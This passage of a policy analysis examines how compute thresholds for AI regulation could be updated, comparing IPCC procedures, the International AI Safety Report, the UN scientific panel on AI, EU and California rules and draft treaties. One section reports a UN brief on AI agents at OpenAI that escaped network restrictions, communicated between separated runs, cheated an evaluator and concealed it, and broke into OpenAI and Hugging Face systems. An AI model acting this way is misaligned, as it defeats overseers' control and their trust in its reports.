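The usual objection is that developers have found other ways to add capability. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so each answer takes more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that switching to them is equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, that is about 27 months of progress. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, can save even more. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's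 capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute.

GPT-5 shows that a model trained with less compute can be more capable. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. A threshold set between their training totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

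Defenders of thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, answer that compute is only a first filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that data, algorithms and finished models are harder than compute for outsiders to detect, restrict or measure.

Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give anyone better ones for 10^25 FLOP. A cap on the largest models would therefore also limit the models distilled from them, provided that no stronger model to distill from already existed when the cap took effect.

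These replies work well for a reporting rule, where capability tests can correct the filter's mistakes. They are less convincing for a prohibition, because a developer who stays below the limit may never face a test. A treaty that banned larger runs would also have to test the strongest models below the limit, or count post-training and the teacher model's compute towards the total. In either case, the panel would have to state which gains its halving time includes, because a figure for pretraining alone would leave out the whole effect of reasoning models.

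### Three sample findings

The following findings are illustrations, and no panel has approved them.

> The training compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance has fallen since 2012 (*very high confidence*).

The evidence is robust and agreement is high that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen. Statistical studies, retraining experiments and direct comparisons all find this. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a widely used knowledge test with the same amount of training compute. IPCC authors may state a finding this secure as fact.

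> Between 2012 and 2023, the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 5 to 14 months (*medium confidence*).

Both evidence and agreement are medium. Two different methods gave 8.4 and 11 months, both within the range, but one relies on a long extrapolation and the other on a contested assumption. Epoch's newer interval is also wider. The range comes from a 95 per cent interval, which does not by itself justify calling it "extremely likely", because that percentage holds only if the statistical model is right. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty.

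> Since 2023, the training compute needed to match an existing model has halved in less than 8 months (*low confidence*).

Evidence for this finding is limited, and agreement is medium. The newer statistical studies all have central estimates below eight months, but only MIRI's covers this period alone, and several intervals include slower rates. Developers may also have tuned recent models to the benchmarks. The finding still belongs in the summary because, if it is true, a limit based on the older rate would be too high.

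Even these three findings leave out what a treaty most needs, the rate of efficiency progress over the next two years under a binding limit. Restricting compute might slow progress, while AI systems that do AI research might speed it up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models that feedback with compute and human labour held constant, and progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of its simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

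On this question, IPCC authors would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no confidence level. A formula for the limit can't use that answer. A treaty could require governments to fix in advance the chance of holding capability constant, but they would then be asking for a probability that authors should not give under the IPCC's guidance. The review could instead collect its authors' private estimates, publish the spread as expert judgement and let the treaty specify which percentile to use. That would mean dropping the requirement of high confidence, which should be stated in the summary.

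### Five months or fourteen

The decline formula turns these differences into very different limits. Each row below starts from 10^25 FLOP.

| Assumed halving time | Cut over two years | New limit in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (60-fold a year) | 3,600-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| 3.6 months | 100-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 28-fold | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 8-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 3.3-fold | 3.0 × 10^24 |
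| 18 months | 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^24 |

At the fastest rate, fifteen Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed would reach the limit in a week, so the rule would cover ordinary university research. The size of the cut also depends on rounding. The abstract of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the interval as "around 5 to 14 months". A lower end of 5 months implies a 28-fold cut, but the unrounded figure of 4.5 months implies a 40-fold cut.

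If governments assume 5 months and the truth is 14, the limit will be 8.5 times too low and will block runs that nobody meant to stop. The opposite error would make the limit 8.5 times too high and let through models that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

A cautious body should use the 5-month end of the range for a prohibition, because governments can raise a limit that proves too strict but cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. The middle of the range would do for a reporting rule, where a mistake does much less harm.

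The case for caution still rests on a judgement about harm. Let p be the probability that the true halving time is 5 months, and 1 − p the probability that it is 14. Let H be the harm from a limit that is too high and B the harm from one that is too low. The stricter limit does less harm on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

With p at 10 per cent, H has to be more than nine times B. Scientists can try to estimate p, but the ratio of H to B is a political judgement. A country with many start-ups training just above 3 × 10^23 FLOP would lose much more from the stricter limit than one whose companies all train below that level.

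Authors can influence that choice through their wording. The same estimate could be stated reassuringly, as "the halving time is very likely longer than 5 months", or alarmingly, as "there is up to a 10 per cent chance that the limit is far too high". Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider stating the chances both ways, and to report unlikely outcomes that would have serious consequences.

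Governments could also set the limit too low by applying caution repeatedly. If each review started from the previous limit and assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 5 months when it actually halves every 14, the limit would be 72 times too low after four years. Each review should instead measure again how much compute the original capability needs, and apply the cautious rate only until the next review.

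## Two AI science panels without government approval of the text

Findings like the three samples could reach governments without a plenary. Two international bodies already publish assessments of AI without government approval of the wording. The International AI Safety Report has come out twice since January 2025, and a United Nations panel of 40 experts published its first report in July 2026, four months after it first met. Both publish much faster than the IPCC, but governments have made almost no commitments about how they will use the results.

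### The chair's final say

The International AI Safety Report began at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there wanted a shared account of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to produce it. The UK government said that good practice at the IPCC had inspired the project's guiding principles, but those principles give governments a much smaller role than the IPCC does.

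Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report. He decides its scope, appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on the content and wording. A secretariat helps him recruit writers but cannot overrule his choices. The writers should come from a range of backgrounds, but unlike the IPCC's rules, these set no minimum number of authors from developing countries. Because the field moves so quickly, the writers may cite work that has not been peer-reviewed if it is of high quality.

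Governments take part by nominating one adviser each. The advisers meet at least twice during the writing and comment on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus, and if that fails, the chair decides. The advisers then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

An adviser can therefore at most add a dissenting footnote and can't remove a sentence. In an IPCC plenary, by contrast, the threat of a footnote works because the objecting government would rather see the passage deleted.

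The advisers also differ from the delegates at an IPCC session. Those listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 include several professors and officials, as well as Japan's nominee, the chief technology officer of Sony. According to the notice, they will promote the findings in their own countries, but a professor who does so commits only herself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their part in that edition as "technical feedback only" and adds that neither they nor the report endorses any particular policy.

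### Two editions and a missing nominee

The writers finished an interim version in May 2024, six months after the summit. The full first edition was due by the end of that year and came out on 29 January 2025. Two short updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second edition came out on 3 February 2026. It is 220 pages long and draws on the work of more than 100 experts, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview with the chair.

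A full edition has taken about a year. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a fixed compute limit would become nearly three times too high between one edition and the next. The shorter updates could reduce that error if a treaty let them change the limit.

Thirty nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The United States was one of the thirty, and a lawyer from its Commerce Department still held its seat in July 2025. Twenty-nine nations, including China and India but not the United States, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition.

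The American absence did not delay publication, because the procedure required no government's consent. The United States also lost nothing by staying out. If treaty partners ever cited this report's evidence in asking Washington to tighten a limit on American companies, officials could truthfully reply that they had taken no part in the report.

The project depends heavily on one other government, the UK's. According to the UK government (2025), Britain will keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home. The secretariat's staff work in the UK AI Security Institute. The IPCC's budget is precarious too, but more than one country pays into it.

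### Forty members and a General Assembly vote

The UN panel took longer to set up. A temporary advisory body proposed it in 2024, and that September governments endorsed the idea in the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations over its terms. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes these negotiations as arduous. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others discuss the panel's annual report.

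The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. If the same restriction applied to a threshold review, the reviewers could say nothing about a defence ministry's training run, even one far above the threshold.

Scientists could apply directly to join the panel, which they cannot do at the IPCC. An open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The secretary-general recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, for three-year terms, with no more than two from any country. He was supposed to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, but governments had no right to a seat.

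The panel accepted about 1.5 per cent of applicants, compared with the IPCC's 18 per cent. This lower acceptance rate does not mean the panel would be better at estimating algorithmic efficiency. Its seven subject areas include agriculture, human rights and child safety, so only some of its members can be specialists in how developers train models.

The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, although it had passed the founding resolution by consensus. Two of the 40 members are nevertheless American. The panel first met on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

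### The argument over a channel for governments

Governments disagreed about how independent of them the panel should be, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a limited link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. The Global North opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows their position at first hand but is not a neutral source on the Global North's.

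He doesn't explain the split in terms of interests, but they could plausibly account for it. The United States and Europe have many AI researchers, whose papers any scientific panel will cite. A country with few researchers has little influence over the literature and may see a formal role for governments as its only way to have a say. Bert Bolin had seen similar distrust in the IPCC's early years.

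The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed one compromise, in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. According to Oweke, governments instead settled for a vague resolution that left out the panel's rules of procedure. The panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write and then apply those rules themselves, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of governments decides them.

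Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet Oweke counts four members whose primary jobs are at big American technology firms. A threshold review would probably want some people like them, for the same reason that the ozone panel includes refrigeration consultants. The ozone panel publishes its members' declarations of interest. UN panel members must also disclose their interests, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report contains no individual declarations.

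Tucker and colleagues make the same complaint about funding. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. They say this is not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come only from hostile outsiders.

Governments also tried to limit the UN bureaucracy's role. Oweke reports that they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred a wider group of UN agencies. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

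### A report in four months

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. To meet that date, the panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It describes the text as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. It planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards.

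Tucker and colleagues think the report shows too little disagreement. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement, and 40 experts from so many fields must have disagreed about something. The panel also doesn't explain in the report how it chose its topics. The report gives a lot of space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which several prominent members study, and readers cannot tell whether this emphasis is due to the evidence or to who was on the panel.

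Their criticism of the evidence bears more directly on compute thresholds. The panel warns that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, but it bases its claims about capability on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One of its figures comes from a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The criticism is fair, though the panel had few alternatives. A threshold review would also depend on the companies for much of its data, and would at least have to explain how it had checked that data.

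That figure also went out of date quickly, since METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is already below the panel's range. The panel's next annual report will inform a second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. A treaty relying only on annual reports would have used the older range for most of a year.

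### Overlapping people and sources

Agreement between the two bodies gives governments less reason for confidence in an estimate than independent agreement would, because the bodies share people and one cites the other. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, India's adviser on the report, is a member of the panel, and Amandeep Gill, the UN's adviser on the report, coordinates the panel's secretariat. The panel also repeatedly cites the report's 2026 edition, including for the report's central point that governments must often act before the evidence is clear. IPCC authors would therefore be wrong to count the two as separate lines of evidence when they agree.

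In the proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Pouget and colleagues suggested that a UN assessment and the independent report could share advisers, experts or staff, but warned that too close a connection could slow or compromise the independent report and make the UN process less inclusive.

They had also wanted the UN's assessment to be the slower of the two, with governments closely involved. But the UN panel reports every year too, and gives governments no role in its text. AI now has two fast assessments led by scientists and no slower one written with governments' help.

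### A brief on the summer's incident

Between annual reports, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish thematic briefs on subjects of its choice. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first of these, was released on 21 September 2026. It describes how AI agents (systems that can plan and carry out tasks on their own) escaped their restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI between May and July. The agents got around limits on their network access, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the brief, nobody had directed the individual steps.

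The panel based the brief on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers, as options for governments to consider, but it made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

Oweke writes that briefs face less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel put this one online as an "advance unedited version" and said it would post updated versions at the same address, with the earlier ones listed below. So it expects to make some corrections after publication, whereas IPCC authors have to answer reviewers' comments before publication. The panel published the brief less than three months after the incident ended. The IPCC's quickest document, the Technical Paper, needs at least eight weeks for comments alone.

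Lighter review suited this subject fairly well, because the brief mainly covers one series of events that the companies and an outside investigator had already described. Lighter review is more of a problem where the panel draws general conclusions. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Delegates at an IPCC session would probably have spent hours on that sentence and might have deleted it. Here no government could change it, but no outside reviewer had to agree that the evidence supported it either.

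A threshold review could use briefs for sudden changes, such as a new method that cut the compute needed for training fivefold. A few experts could report on it within weeks, long before the next full review. But if the brief estimated a fivefold saving and the true saving was twofold, a limit based on it would be 2.5 times too low. A treaty could deal with such errors by letting a brief lower the limit for only a few months, until a full review confirmed or replaced the estimate.

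### Confidence language and compute limits

The UN panel expresses uncertainty mostly in ordinary words. It writes, for instance, that progress in AI capabilities "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". One reader may take "potentially" to mean a 30 per cent chance and another a 70 per cent chance. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to adopt calibrated language, so that readers can see how strong the evidence is for each position. The panel does list subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as the effect of AI on jobs and how well existing governance measures work, but this does not separate nearly certain findings from probable ones.

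The rules for the first International AI Safety Report require the writers to state clearly where experts agree, explain why they disagree elsewhere, and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The rules do not set a scale for confidence or likelihood.

Neither body can recommend a compute threshold, because both must avoid prescribing policy. The UN panel discusses another kind of threshold, the levels of risk above which some AI companies say they will restrict a model. It points out that the companies define these levels themselves and that there is no standard test or outside check.

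The International AI Safety Report comes closer to what a threshold review needs. Its 2026 edition gives a range for efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year, or 4 to 36 times over two years. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have to fall to between 2.8 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 over two years, a ninefold range. A range is good enough for a report that only informs governments. If a treaty took its numbers from this report, the writers would have to add a central estimate or give the probability of different values within the range.

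### What governments have agreed to

The next table compares the first report from each body with the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C.

| | IPCC, 1.5 °C report | International AI Safety Report, first edition | UN panel, preliminary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to publication | 34 months from the request | 15 months from the summit | 10 months from the resolution, 4 from the first meeting |
| Review of drafts | Three rounds, with 42,001 comments | Advisers nominated by governments | Wider consultation after publication |
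| Final say on the text | Governments and authors together, for the summary | The chair | The 40 members |
| What governments did | Approved the summary line by line | Nominated advisers | Founded the panel and appointed its members |

The comparison slightly favors the AI bodies, because the 1.5 °C report had to wait for new research and the UN panel calls its report preliminary. The six-day plenary in Incheon accounts for little of the difference in time. The AI bodies saved far more time by doing without the IPCC's long rounds of review and by not waiting for governments to agree on an outline.

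Those rounds of review also make it harder for critics to dismiss an IPCC report. Dropping the plenary or shortening the reviews would make a threshold review faster, but the evidence from these two bodies does not show which would do more damage. Shorter reviews would probably hurt its credibility with scientists more, while dropping the plenary would reduce its support from governments.

That support is already weak. Nothing obliges a government to respond to either body, and the United Nations describes the Global Dialogue as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, a summary of a session with digital ministers, records a call for stronger political will to act on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio told Transformer that "the ball is in policymakers' hands". Neither remark suggests that governments had quickly turned the findings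 into rules, though some officials may have used them without leaving a public record.

Governments can act on AI without waiting for a panel. In June 2026, before the UN panel had published anything, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two of its most advanced models worldwide. Tucker and colleagues point out that the department imposed and lifted the 18-day suspension at its own discretion, without any process set out in law. They fear that the panel's criticism of existing rules will encourage more such interventions. An approved report might restrain a government a little, because officials would have to explain why they were ignoring findings they had accepted.

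### From approving sentences to choosing authors

The UN panel was still political even though governments do not approve its text. Governments have more reason to care who the experts are when they cannot change what the experts write. Developing countries argued for more influence over nominations, and the United States voted against the members before they had written anything.

A binding limit would make that much worse. Suppose a treaty took its halving time from a report whose chair had the final say, as in the International AI Safety Report. After two years, the limit would be 3.5 times lower if the chair had chosen 5 months rather than 8. Both figures fall within the published confidence interval, so neither choice would be a scientific error. Governments would want to know the candidates' views before appointing a chair, and a country with large AI companies would try to block anyone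 known to favour short estimates.

The treaty could reduce the stakes by using the median of all the authors' private estimates. If nine authors gave 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9, 11 and 14 months, the median would be 8. If the author who gave 14 had instead given 30 to protect an employer or a government, the average would rise from 7.8 to 9.6 months, but the median would still be 8. A government would have to influence several appointments to move the median, but only one if there were a single chair.

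## How the European Union and California update compute thresholds

The European Union can change its compute threshold in about four months without asking any other government. But the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in September 2026, more than a year after France and Germany began pressing for a higher one. California gives its officials less power. A state agency recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them.

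### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are slow to measure, so the law uses training compute as a proxy. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

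A company above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A badly chosen threshold does less damage than it would in a ban, because officials can correct mistakes one model at a time.

Companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) think a developer can usually be sure that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run. The notice could therefore be due anywhere from a week before the run starts to a week after. They would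 prefer a first notice when the company allocates chips to the training run, followed by fuller reports after training and when the model is final.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, the date given in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

### Three months to object

The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, which lets it amend a limited part of a law without new legislation. It must first consult experts named by the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Once it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object.

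The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended many other parts of the AI Act, restates these rules. Either institution can extend the objection period by another three months. If both say before it ends that they will not object, the new threshold can take effect at once.

Blocking the change takes a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, which weighs governments partly by population. A single delegation can hold up a sentence at the IPCC, but an EU government that objected to a new threshold would have to persuade many others within three months to stop it from taking effect.

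With an eight-month halving time, a limit that was right when the Commission adopted it would be 1.3 times too high after three months and 1.7 times too high after six. Both errors are much smaller than the 19-fold error that a 34-month review would allow.

The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but any threshold already in force would remain. The current grant runs until August 2029 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

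### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed 60 experts to its scientific panel in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Their advice covers subjects including systemic risks and how to classify models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

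Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission selects the panel's members from people who answer an open call. At least four-fifths of the 60 seats must go to citizens of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and each of these 30 countries should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants. Citizens of other countries can hold at most 12 seats.

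Panel members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the panel publishes their declarations of interest. They are paid for tasks the AI Office requests. The IPCC allows its authors to work in industry and does not pay them.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model if a simple majority of its members (31 of 60) agrees. The member leading a task can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company if a third of the panel supports the request, but the AI Office may refuse, for example to protect trade secrets. Only the few members working on the task see the information the company provides.

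An alert concerns a particular model. The panel has no vote on the threshold, and the Commission can change the number without its consent.

### How the Joint Research Centre study would set the number

Erben and colleagues say regulators must weigh three things when they set a threshold: which models and risks they want to catch, how many models they have the staff to assess, and what the rules will cost developers. Their study gives their own opinions, not the Commission's position. One of the colleagues, Lennart Heim, also co-wrote the earlier study with Koessler.

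They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP at various dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With 2,007 models, each staff member would have about 56 to assess.

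This advice conflicts with the formula for T(t), which lowers the limit to hold capability constant. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to rise with the training compute of leading models, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Over the three years since EU lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023, holding capability constant would have required lowering the threshold to about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, if the compute needed halved every eight months. If the largest models' compute grew fourfold a year, keeping the threshold at the same fraction of it would have meant raising the threshold to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a thousand times higher.

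Better measurements of efficiency cannot determine whether a compute threshold should follow the most advanced models or fall as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk supports the first approach, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. A treaty meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would need a threshold that falls.

The study describes three ways of updating the number:

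- **A formula tied to the largest models**, such as one-tenth of the biggest known training run. It adjusts by itself, but it makes planning harder for developers, ignores efficiency gains and gives leading companies a reason to choose carefully what they disclose.
- **Reviews at fixed dates**, which allow proper consultation. Companies can time their training runs around them, and a breakthrough may come just after one ends.
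- **Continuous assessment by an expert body**, which can respond quickly but needs permanent staff and leaves companies less certain about the rules.

Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds twice a year, with continuous assessment by the AI Office or a similar body in between. They also suggest publishing projected ranges in advance, because a training run typically takes two to six months and developers need to know which rules will apply when it ends. With two reviews a year, the three-month objection period would take up half of each cycle. If the Parliament or the Council extended it every time, each new threshold would take effect when the next one was due.

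### Counting the FLOP

A threshold also needs a counting rule. Erben and colleagues compare two methods. One multiplies a model's active parameters by its training data and by six, the formula that outside researchers use. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips would have taken about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total that the parameter formula gives. A more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 7 per cent more.

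The study recommends hardware records as the main method, because they are simpler and reveal less about a company's techniques. It also recommends that companies report the figures from both methods so that regulators can compare them. The comparison would catch only crude cheating, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A company that had used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9 × 10^24 under one method without raising much suspicion.

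Deciding which computation counts is harder. Erben and colleagues would count work that directly changes the released model's parameters and leave out abandoned experiments. By the same principle, they would exclude the compute used to generate training data with an older model, but they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

Under one of the paper's rules, a developer who combines ten existing models into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each input, would normally count only the compute of the one that took the most. If each of the ten took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the combined model would stay below the threshold, although together they took 9 × 10^25. The paper acknowledges that developers could hide compute this way, but reports no evidence of it becoming common.

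### Still 10^25

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 on updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision.

By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, even though it expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties.

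Lawmakers could have changed the threshold themselves in the Digital Omnibus, but they did not amend Article 51. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10^25 on 3 September. A delegated act adopted after that date is unlikely to have taken effect by early December unless the Parliament and the Council both waived their right to object, so the threshold has probably not changed.

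*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the delegated act as an example of how regulators can revise thresholds quickly. The Commission can act quickly under this power, but it decides when to do so, and Article 51 sets no review date.

### California's yearly review

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. As signed, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

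By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update the definition. It must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. It must also prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can check, and consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards.

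The legislature can ignore the advice. SB 1047, an earlier bill vetoed by the governor, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Under SB 53, changing the threshold requires a bill that passes both chambers and survives any veto. An ordinary bill prompted by the first report would probably take effect in January 2028, a year after the report. Lawmakers can act within days if two-thirds of each chamber declare a bill urgent, but they seldom have reason to consider a technical definition urgent.

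The table sets both procedures beside the fast IPCC-style review sketched earlier.

| | EU | California | Fast IPCC-style review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | AI Office, with outside advice | Department of Technology | Authors chosen for the review |
| Who decides | Commission | Legislature | Governments, by consensus |
| Who can block | A majority in the Parliament or the Council | Either chamber, or the governor by veto | Any government |
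| Normal minimum time | About 4 months | Up to a year after the report | About 9 months |
| Shortest lawful time | About a month, if both institutions waive objections | Days, with two-thirds majorities | No fixed minimum |

### A number made in Brussels or Sacramento

A decision left to one jurisdiction is still political. France and Germany had their own companies in mind when they asked for a higher threshold, and countries outside the EU had no formal way to respond. If the Commission raised the threshold, people in Kenya or Brazil would use the same models, which would now receive less European scrutiny, and their governments would have had no say in the change.

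The EU also has a narrower choice of experts, because its nationality rule and ban on company employees exclude most of the people who run the largest training experiments. The Commission can partly make up for this by demanding information from companies that sell in Europe, a power no IPCC author has. It has less reach over hardware, since about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore expect that checking companies' figures against cloud providers' records would require enforcement abroad or help from governments such as the United States.

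The EU's threshold can affect companies in other countries even if their governments do not accept it. A developer that wants European customers has to follow the European rules wherever it trains its models. This works for a duty to report and assess, because complying costs far less than losing the market. It would not work for a ban on training, because the United States and China would be unlikely to let the Commission decide which runs their companies could carry out at home, and a developer could avoid the rule by keeping a model out of Europe.

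Governments might still arrive at the same threshold by copying one another. California's figure matches the one in the revoked US executive order, and the EU would match both if it followed the advice to move to 10^26. But each would remain free to change its number alone. If the EU then raised its threshold to keep pace with the largest models while California lowered its own to hold the level of capability constant, developers would again face two different thresholds, and no common body would be responsible for reconciling them.

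## Draft treaty bodies, and one threshold revision run through each

Several draft treaties would give one international body the job of changing a common threshold. Most describe chips and inspections in more detail than how that body would decide. The procedures they do describe differ on who can block a change. They also differ on which limit applies while governments disagree, and that limit can matter as much as the vote.

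### Bans from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four focus on verification and name no threshold. The other four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the limit at 10^25. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and others) both set it at 10^27 and require licences from 10^25. At an eight-month halving time, the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest limits equals more than six and a half years of progress.

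*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals that would start regulating at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, at or below the EU's threshold. One was Miotti's own draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a far stricter proposal than *A Narrow Path* that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Training became more efficient between the two proposals, so on compute alone *A Narrow Path* would allow much more capable models.

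Miotti wanted governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. He also wanted an international agency to adjust it, but governments would negotiate the agency's creation only after the treaty was in place. His draft's articles on revision include no voting rule, so it is unclear whether governments could overrule the agency at their meetings.

### A director, two vetoes and thirty days

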